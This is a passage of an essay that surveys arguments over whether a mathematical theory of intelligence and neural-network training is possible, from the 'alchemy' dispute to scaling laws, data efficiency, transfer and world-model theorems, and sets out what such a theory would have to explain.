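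Cryptography was Kosoy's other example. People have used secret codes since ancient times, but in the 1930s there was almost no theory of them, and Shannon's later theory ignored limits on an eavesdropper's computing power. Designers can now often show that breaking a system would require solving a problem mathematicians believe is very hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but the security of many systems depends on a small number of well-studied conjectures. Kosoy hoped for something similar in AI. The example is encouraging because cryptography once looked just as messy as AI. However, cryptographers can choose systems that suit their proofs, while AI companies choose the networks that perform best.

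Another participant in the discussion raised a different worry, that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. Multiplying two square tables of numbers is an example. For tables with two rows and two columns, the method taught in schools needs 8 multiplications, while one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 7. One can split larger tables into quarters and apply either method repeatedly. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, this takes

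$$8^{10} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion} \quad \text{or} \quad 7^{10} \approx 282 \text{ million}$$

multiplications. Strassen's method is harder to follow, and later methods that need even fewer multiplications for very large tables are much more complicated. If intelligence is similar, the most capable minds may have no short description.

Kosoy answered that a theory could cover this possibility too. Either there is a best algorithm that people can find and understand, or there is an endless series of better and longer ones, and mathematicians might be able to prove which is true. A theory of intelligence would then describe how ability depends on a program's length and the computing power it uses. This seems to be a sound defence of the possibility of a theory, but if the series is endless, engineers might mainly learn from the theory that there is no shortcut. The other participant also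 noted that machine learning can easily find an algorithm that works well but has a long description and is hard to prove anything about, a description that fits language models.

In 2020, Ngo restated the core disagreement as how much we can learn about the AI systems people worry about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. This is a clearer question than whether intelligence resembles momentum. Results about AIXI are exact in the limiting case, but researchers have so far learned little from them about existing systems.

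Ngo has since written that his position shifted dramatically over several years and that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticised. He thinks that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics, and he gives game theory as a central example of the study of intelligent agents. When a reader asked him to explain the change, he could offer only a related piece of writing. His reversal matters because sceptics still use his comparison with fitness, but it doesn't refute his earlier arguments, which each have to be judged on their merits.

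### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, started a more public argument in December 2017. They had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an old paper with lasting influence. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the growing number of tricks that work well in practice but researchers understand very poorly.

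Rahimi and Recht said in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. They were asking mainly for better experiments, not more mathematical theory. They thought too many researchers tried things until something beat a benchmark. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, and to justify a method with "because it worked" only as a last resort.

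One of the researchers' examples of fragile training turned out to be an ordinary software bug. A change in rounding had turned a setting of the Adam optimiser from 0.999 into 1. Adam divides by 1 minus a power of this setting, so the computer was dividing by zero. Two other examples were more troubling because tiny differences in rounding led training to a very different solution. These differences arise because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total.

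Researchers also described a problem with looking for laws of training. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent or a similar method can train it, so the designs they keep suit that method. A different method that reduces the training error faster may then do worse on new data. Some apparent laws of neural networks could therefore reflect which designs engineers kept.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook, thought Ali Rahimi's speech was insulting and wrong. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as with the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. LeCun said this happens because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He compared complaining that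 AI had no theory yet to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later developed a theory of how such engines work.

LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though the networks worked, because other methods came with mathematical guarantees. He compared this to looking under a street light for car keys you know you lost somewhere else.

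LeCun's history is only partly right, since the theory of computation came before the electronic computer. His examples are also all technologies that eventually got a theory, so they can't show that AI will get one. His practical conclusion, that it makes sense to use a method that works, holds whether or not anyone ever explains the method. Rahimi and Recht hadn't denied this, and they said explicitly that they weren't asking the field to slow down. Windows on Theory adds that the street light is a sensible place to start for someone who wants to understand the area rather than find keys. Theorists who study deep linear networks are starting there.

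Both sides later did some of what the other had asked for. In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results (Live Science, *Google AI Expert*). Awesome Capital (2018) adds that researchers should check whether an improvement in one area makes another worse, and that Recht wanted AI researchers to study small "toy problems", as physicists do. Rahimi also wrote that alchemy had worked, since alchemists invented metallurgy and ways of making medicines and glass, though they also believed they could turn other metals into gold.

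According to the programme for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* workshop, LeCun said in a 2019 talk that the field would greatly benefit from better theoretical understanding, and he described work on such theory as a kind of physical science. Facebook AI (2021) announced a book, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, that aimed to explain neural networks from first principles. The argument continued at a conference workshop, where Kolter (2024) gave what he called "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*.

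In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that scientists succeed by finding a description that leaves out whatever they can't predict, as the ideal gas law leaves out individual molecules. He thinks finding such descriptions is also at the root of intelligence. But he says that some collective behaviour, such as that of a pile of sand or certain superconducting materials, can't usefully be reduced to a few equations, and that scientists can instead train a neural network to predict it without explaining it. He mentions the emergence of intelligence from neurons in the same discussion. If intelligence is such a case, researchers might be able to predict well what a network will do but have no formal theory.

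### Whether people could understand intelligence in principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. They too think today's AI looks more like alchemy than chemistry. But in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the book's website, they argue that a "chemistry" of AI is possible, for four reasons.

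The first argument for a theory is that people who declare something beyond understanding have usually been wrong. Vitalists, for example, held that chemistry and physics could never explain life. This is a good reason to expect that people can understand intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect an exact theory of it, because biologists proved the vitalists wrong by explaining many separate processes and still have no formula for life.

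Their second reason is that intelligence has regularities. A bee's brain suits it to life in a hive but doesn't enable it to build a dam. Human brains evolved when people were chipping hand axes, and much the same brains later designed nuclear reactors without evolving a special region for the task. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that human genes exploit some underlying pattern that is useful again and again. The example rules out a separate mental tool for every task, but people could still be combining a fixed set of tools in new ways. Salamon and colleagues similarly suggested that people handle abstract ideas partly by reusing abilities that evolved for vision.

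Some researchers argue that there must be an undiscovered level of explanation between single neurons and everyday psychology. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than any formal model of the brain can, so your behaviour must have a structure nobody has yet written down. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke many times, word for word, which suggests that a stable calculation produces it. These are plausible reasons to think researchers could model particular minds much better, but a model of one person's jokes might not apply to anyone else.

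Researchers who argue for a theory also point to progress. Computer scientists have exact ways to weigh a hypothesis's simplicity against its fit with the evidence, including Solomonoff's, and programmers understand every part of the chess computer Deep Blue. Yudkowsky and Soares say the questions about simplicity are solved, but this seems too strong because Solomonoff's answer depends on the choice of reference machine. Deep Blue shows that people can fully understand a machine that outplays them at chess, but its makers wrote it by hand for a single game.

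Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there may be no short, complete description of how a language model works. They compare this to a burning log, where nobody can predict which ember will float off first, but people know what fire is and can control it. The web page *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* gives the short answer "Probably". It cites small successes, such as the discovery that some models call 9.11 greater than 9.9 because they treat the numbers as dates. It also says that nobody knows exactly why language models choose the chess moves they do.

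### Whether a theory could come in time

A theory may be possible and still come too late to be useful. Quanta Magazine points out that people built and sailed ships for thousands of years before the equations of fluid motion appeared in the nineteenth century. Shipbuilders could learn from the ships that sank, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. They say humanity is nowhere near a mature science of intelligence. To them, whether such a science is possible matters mainly for what people should do after they stop the race to build more powerful systems.

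Sceptics point to the decades of failed attempts at a theory. How much these failures count against one depends on how likely success was in each year. Suppose someone starts with even odds that people can find a theory, and thinks that if they can, the chance of finding it is 2 per cent a year. After 40 years without one, the probability that it can be found is

$$\frac{0.98^{40}}{0.98^{40} + 1} \approx 0.31.$$

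If only the 14 years since 2012 count, because capable networks didn't exist before then, the probability is 0.43. If the chance of success each year were 5 per cent, the probability would be 0.11 for the longer period and 0.33 for the 14 years. These starting numbers are invented, but they show that the probability depends on which years are counted.

Simon and colleagues would give the earlier decades much less weight as evidence against a theory. They add that the field has since grown a great deal and attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. This is a reasonable argument that the chance of finding a theory in any given year is higher than it used to be. It also means that another decade without a theory would be stronger evidence against one than the earlier decades were.

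The probability that a theory can be found may be much higher than the probability that it will be found in time. By the same calculation, someone who puts the probability that a theory can be found at 0.43, and the chance of finding it each year at 2 per cent if it can, should assign a probability of only about 0.08 to finding it within the next ten years.

Another argument about timing is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do, so people don't need to develop a theory. This argument assumes that a theory is possible. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful, and that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own. They expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI. They also think that people will have to oversee AI systems, unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can read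 will make oversight easier.

LeCun likewise expects AI to remain a research tool "for a long time", with people supervising it as they would a doctoral student. Neither forecast is a safe basis for planning, because AI systems' ability to do research is changing quickly. LeCun himself notes that a computer can run a program or check a proof automatically, which allows a system to grade its own attempts. Predictions about training are also easy to test, because a system can train a small network and compare the result with the prediction. The theory of neural networks may therefore suit automated research unusually well.

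Choosing what to define would be harder to automate. Turing persuaded people by analysing what a clerk does, and Shannon relied on the consequences of his definitions to justify them. No automatic check can establish that a new quantity deserves to be called intelligence. If the theory is meant to make powerful AI safe, a theory that only a powerful AI could produce might come too late. People would also have to be able to check it.

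### What expert opinion can show

AI researchers who succeed at building neural networks may still be poor judges of whether there will be a theory of them. Lord Kelvin helped found thermodynamics, but he was not a reliable judge of whether chemistry could explain life. In 1903 he wrote that biologists were once more coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces, although Buchner had fermented sugar without living cells six years earlier.

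Experts' reports of what they have tried and where it failed are more reliable than their predictions about a general theory, partly because people who doubt that one exists are unlikely to spend their careers looking for it. Simon and colleagues say their optimism is far from universal. Imbue, which funds Simon's research, published an interview, *Learning mechanics*, in which the interviewer calls their claim "a little bit controversial in the field".

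A survey could at least show how common each view is. The survey Chen cites covered researchers' views on definitions of intelligence, but someone can accept a definition and still doubt that it will lead to any laws. A more useful survey would include separate questions on whether an exact theory is possible, whether people will find it, and by when. It would also have to distinguish a theory of training from a theory of intelligence, since a researcher could reasonably expect the first and not the second.

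## What a mature theory would have to explain

People who argue about whether a theory of intelligence is possible often don't say what it would explain. Several research groups have published aims specific enough to turn into questions, and one can ask what observation would show that someone had answered each question.

### What researchers want from a theory

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. In a fundamental theory, every assumption about a network's weights should eventually follow from the training rule. A comprehensive theory would cover training, internal representations and final weights in a single account, though not in every detail. A useful one would reduce the need to tune settings, help people choose training data and give AI safety work a firmer basis. A humble one would have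 explicit limits on where it applies. The list suits a theory modelled on mechanics, but Carnot's theory of heat engines was neither fundamental nor comprehensive by these standards.

They also list ten open questions that they expect theorists to answer within about a decade. Four concern the training process: whether finite networks approximate infinite ones, whether theory can eliminate every hyperparameter, how the curvature of the loss affects what a network learns, and why some optimisers work better than others. Three concern the result: whether training favours functions that are simple in some exact sense, how to define the "features" that networks learn, and in what sense separately trained models end up alike. The other three are how to find solvable models that are both deep and nonlinear, how to develop a theory of natural data, and how to calculate scaling exponents in advance.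 None of the ten concerns where goals come from or why abilities are uneven.

In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the Stanford physicist Ganguli (2026) calls for a single science of brains and machines, with four parts. Physicists would analyse how large networks learn, and neuroscientists would study why brains need less data and energy than machines and make fewer absurd mistakes. Engineers would build hardware, some of it quantum, that computes directly through physical processes. Researchers would also experiment on "digital twins", computer models that predict how a particular brain responds. Ganguli also directs a Simons Foundation collaboration, funded at up to $2 million a year, that studies how large networks "learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine".

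The writer Kevin Kelly asks more basic questions in The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*. He asks what is the smallest thing that produces intelligence, whether people and machines share some ingredient of it, how to measure it, whether it is one thing or several, and how much energy it requires.

These programmes agree that engineering has got ahead of the science, but they disagree about how much one theory could cover. Simon and colleagues limit their theory to neural networks. According to the announcement of Piantadosi's 2026 talk, *One idea the science of intelligent systems needs*, a Berkeley seminar series starts from the premise that this century will produce universal principles for biological and machine intelligence. Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues wrote *Mathematics of Intelligences* after a 2024 research programme that also covered ant colonies and slime moulds,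 and they were careful not to claim that one framework would work for every intelligent system.

Together the lists suggest seven questions. The table gives a test for each, and no current theory passes any of them in full.

| What needs explaining | How to tell that a theory explains it |
|---|---|
| Why some systems learn from far less data | It gives the number of examples that a child and a network will each need for a new task, before either starts |
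| Why skill carries over to some new tasks and not others | It ranks fifty untried tasks by how much a given course of training will improve them |
| Why abilities are uneven | It identifies the tasks a new model will fail, before anyone tests the model |
| What sets the gains from scale | It gives the loss and the abilities of a model ten times larger, from measurements of the data and the design |
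| What people, animals and machines share | An equation fitted to one kind of learner predicts another kind without refitting |
| How goals and planning arise | It predicts from the training what a system will pursue in a new situation, and how many steps ahead it will plan |
| What no system of a given size or energy can do | It gives a maximum that good systems approach and none exceeds |

### Learning from less data

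Children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while modern language models often train on one trillion to ten trillion, according to *Baby Scale* (2026). Ganguli puts the gap at a factor of 100,000 and calculates that a person would need about 240,000 years to read a model's training text. He suspects that teaching explains part of the gap. Adults put lessons in a sensible order, and children choose their own experiments. No child could learn much from an adult who only read out random sentences from the internet and revealed the next word.

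The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, lets researchers test such explanations. Entrants train models on fewer than 10 million words in one of its two main tracks and fewer than 100 million in the other (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Because the amount of text is limited, a better result has to come from the method or the choice of text. One of the organisers' aims is to find out which features of childhood make people efficient learners of language.

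Nobody yet has a formula that turns any such feature into a number of examples. The closest results, the proofs comparing feature-learning networks with lazy ones, cover only very simple tasks. The comparison with children is also uneven, because a child has eyes, ears and an evolved brain, some of which Chollet would count as prior knowledge. Particular explanations can still be tested. For example, if the order of lessons accounts for most of the gap, a network trained on one child's recorded language in its original order should do far better than an identical network trained on the same sentences shuffled.

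### Transfer between tasks

Training on one task often improves performance on another, but tasks that look alike don't necessarily help each other. In *WOVEN* (2026), researchers trained models on images and text, using groups of examples that shared either the action they showed or the kind of reasoning they required. They then compared which benchmarks each group improved, after removing the gains that all groups had in common. The average correlation in patterns of improvement was 0.32 between groups that taught the same kind of reasoning, −0.22 between groups that shared only an action, and −0.23 between groups that shared neither. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports a similar result within mathematics.

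A correlation of 0.32 is modest, and the grouping relies on people's labels for kinds of reasoning. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* also cites earlier work by Guo and colleagues in which some kinds of training changed performance by similar amounts across different skills. Researchers can already measure transfer after training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) defines a transfer index and compares more than 20 models on mathematics, other reasoning and tasks such as conversation. A theory would have to provide a way to measure the relevant similarity before training.

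*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes an exact measure of the overlap between questions for reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by reward. It represents each question as a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. In a simplified model, this overlap determines which preferences for one strategy over another carry over to a new question, but not whether they help. Training on small puzzles might teach a model to check every case, and the habit could carry over to a similar puzzle with a billion cases, where it would be useless. Predicting whether training will help also requires knowing which strategies work on the new task and which ones the model already favoured. The measure would be wrong for a model if two tasks had a large overlap but training on one left the model's strategies on the other unchanged.

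### Uneven abilities

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites findings that larger models can do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks and that more reasoning steps can lower accuracy. Good average performance may also hide such weaknesses from users, a problem that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses mathematically.

One explanation for uneven performance is that a system has learned only parts of something the task depends on. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) tests this with an artificial task built from two known layers. A network trained on the upper layer acquired a patchy version of the lower one, which explained some but not all of its failures. Another explanation is that current systems lack certain general abilities. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking,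 though it assumes, without proving, that such gaps cause the unevenness.

These explanations make different predictions. If patchy knowledge is the cause, supplying the correct lower-layer information should remove the failures. If poor metacognition is the cause, failures should cluster wherever a system has to notice its own mistakes, whatever the subject. The first prediction can be tested in an artificial task, but in a large model researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities the task requires.

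Some unevenness seems unavoidable. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that choose each action from the goal and the current state alone. It proves that any such agent that falls short of the best possible play will do arbitrarily badly compared with the best on some sufficiently long goal, roughly because small shortfalls multiply. An agent with 95 per cent of the best possible success rate at each step has only about 8 per cent over 50 independent steps. The proof applies to every imperfect agent of this kind, so it can't be used to predict which tasks a particular language model will fail.

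### Gains from scale

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) probably gives the best partial answer to any of the seven questions. It starts from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. A model with little training data can't distinguish these weak relations from chance, so it can use only recent words. With more data, it can also use words from further back.

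Two measurements of the text make this exact. The correlation between words $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. Chance fluctuations in a sample of $P$ words fall as $P^{-1/2}$, so the distance over which a model can detect relations grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. The second measurement, $\gamma$, describes how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. What remains to be learned from words further back than $n$ places falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Combining the two gives

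$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)},$$

where $L(P)$ is the loss after training on $P$ words and $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss possible. If $\beta$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 0.3, four times as much text would double the usable distance and cut the avoidable loss by about 19 per cent.

The formula has no constants to adjust. Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ as 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles, and the predicted slopes closely matched the loss of models they trained on each collection. One weakness is that they had to estimate $\gamma$ from trained networks, because long sequences of words are too varied to count directly. But three network designs gave consistent values on the stories, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text rather than of the networks.

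The theory covers only training limited by data, not by parameters or computing power. It also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false of shallow networks. Two deep networks with clearly different slopes on the same text would count against the theory, as would a text whose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ predicted the wrong slope. Even if the theory passes these tests, it predicts a network's loss but not its abilities.

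### What people, animals and machines share

Abbas and colleagues list capacities that appear in very different systems, including perception, memory, planning and search. Search has some of the clearest mathematics. Suppose a bear picks ten berries a minute when it reaches a bush, and the rate falls as the bush empties. If the bear can average at most five berries a minute across the whole forest, including time spent walking between bushes, it should leave when the rate falls to five. This rule is called the marginal value theorem. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off may explain how people search their memories, how children explore a new toy and how groups look for solutions.

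The rule specifies when a searcher should move on. The claim that people, bears and language models follow it is empirical. It would be false for language models if they dropped one line of ideas for another at times unrelated to how productive the first still was.

Systems that all follow the same rule might still work in different ways. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries it out. A bear and a language model might solve the same problem with different procedures and different hardware. Abbas and colleagues say nobody has a mathematical account of how an explanation at one level limits the possibilities at another.

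The evidence from perception is also mixed. Image-recognition networks develop units that respond to edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, but Simon and colleagues note that how far the correspondence extends is controversial. Ganguli stresses the differences. The same kind of network may confidently classify an image as a cat even though it looks like random noise to people.

### Goals and planning

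Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a model of its environment, rather than merely reacting to each situation as it arises. The agent's choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to its actions.

Suppose pushing a door opens it 70 per cent of the time. A tester can offer a robot two goals, either of which counts as success: that the door opens at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or that it opens more than $r$ times. A competent robot pursues the more likely one. By changing $r$ and watching when the robot switches, the tester can estimate the probability that the robot's behaviour depends on. The estimate becomes more accurate as the robot gets more competent or can handle longer goals.

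Lu and colleagues later derived a tighter bound that requires competence only on goals involving the event in question. For an event with a probability of one half, goals of 50 steps and a 5 per cent shortfall from the best possible performance, the bound of Richens and colleagues allows an error of about 0.10, while the newer bound allows about 0.025. But Lu and colleagues' procedure for certifying an agent compares its behaviour with the true probability, which a tester often won't know.

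These theorems assume that the environment is fully visible and has finitely many states, and that someone else supplies the goal. They don't explain why training would give a system its own goals, or establish whether the system uses its model to plan. They also don't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step, whose choices need not reveal anything about how the environment works. One might therefore propose that planning arises only when training rewards results several steps away. A network trained only on immediate results that still planned well towards distant goals would refute this.

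### Limits on size and energy

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proved that a system's size limits what it can learn to predict. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run it and print the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is then wrong every time, although the second program is barely longer than the first. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time and data. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true mathematical statements have no proof, limits the analysis of such predictors beyond a moderate complexity.

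The limit holds however the predictor works, but it concerns sequences designed to defeat the predictor. Ordinary writers don't design their text to do this, so we can infer little from the proof about how large a program must be to predict that text well.

The physical bounds on erasing and storing bits leave a similar gap. Ganguli cites a more relevant result, in which researchers calculated the minimum error of molecular sensors for a given amount of energy. An equivalent for learning would give the minimum error on new tasks for a given amount of energy and data. Nobody has such a bound for realistic tasks, but a single working machine with a lower error would refute it.

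### Three forms a theory could take

A theory of limits would ignore how a learner works, as Carnot ignored the engine's machinery. Kelly imagines engineers using such a theory to find out whether current language models achieve 1 per cent or 90 per cent of what a GPU, the usual chip for AI, physically allows. It could also give the minimum number of examples any learner needs for a given task, which would show whether children are close to that minimum. It would not explain why a model fails a particular question, which skills carry over to other tasks or what goals a system will have. Because of the no-free-lunch theorem, it would also have to assume something about which tasks are likely.

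A universal model of learning would do for learning what the Turing machine did for computation. *Science as attunement, from Galileo to language models* calls for such a model, a "calculus of intuition". Its main evidence is that different learners in a shared world seem to arrive at similar concepts, much as different definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent. This evidence is weaker than what Turing had, because the similarity of two networks depends on how one measures it, while there is a definite answer to whether two definitions of computation pick out the same functions.

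Such a model, if it existed, would explain what people, animals and machines have in common, but it might explain little about how they differ. Turing's theory treats a laptop and a supercomputer as equivalent only because it leaves out speed. A theory that treated a child and a language model as equivalent in the same way would leave out the fact that the model needs a hundred thousand times as many words to learn. In a 2026 talk, Soatto, a vice president at Amazon's cloud-computing business, said that language models are universal, like Turing machines, but work in nearly the opposite way. He also claimed that, once one accounts for time, adding resources eventually improves benchmark scores while reducing "conceptual depth". If he is right about that, universality alone would be a poor guide to how models behave.

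A mechanics of training is the most developed of the three, and the best suited to explaining the gains from scale. With a good theory of data, it could probably also explain how many examples a network needs and some of the unevenness in its abilities. But it wouldn't establish a general limit, because a calculation about one training method can't rule out a better one. It would apply to brains only if they learn by similar rules. It might predict a network's weights without giving a way to identify the network's goals.

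### Several theories without a single quantity

None of the three forms would answer all seven questions, and researchers may end up with a collection of smaller theories. Simon and colleagues already call results such as μP "local theories". Kelly accepts that intelligence may turn out to be like life, too messy for one formula, and says it would be good to find that out soon.

Ganguli's view of understanding fits such an outcome fairly well. He follows the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought people understand a system when they can say something about how its equations will behave without solving them. Physicists know the equations of fluid flow but rarely solve them exactly. They rely on exact solutions for special cases, approximations for others, and experience. Ganguli expects people to understand AI through a similar range of approximations, some simple and some accurate. But physicists'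 approximations all describe the same equations, while theories of transfer, planning and energy use might have nothing in common.

Engineers could work with a collection like that, as biologists work with separate models of foraging and sex ratios. They could predict a model's loss with one theory and its planning with another, but they could not say in general which of two systems is more intelligent.

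One sign of a more unified theory would be a quantity from one theory that also worked in another. For example, Cagnetta and colleagues use two statistics of a network's training text to predict how its loss falls. If the same statistics, measured in the speech children hear, also predicted how quickly those children learn to anticipate the next word, the same mathematics would connect the gains from scale with human learning.
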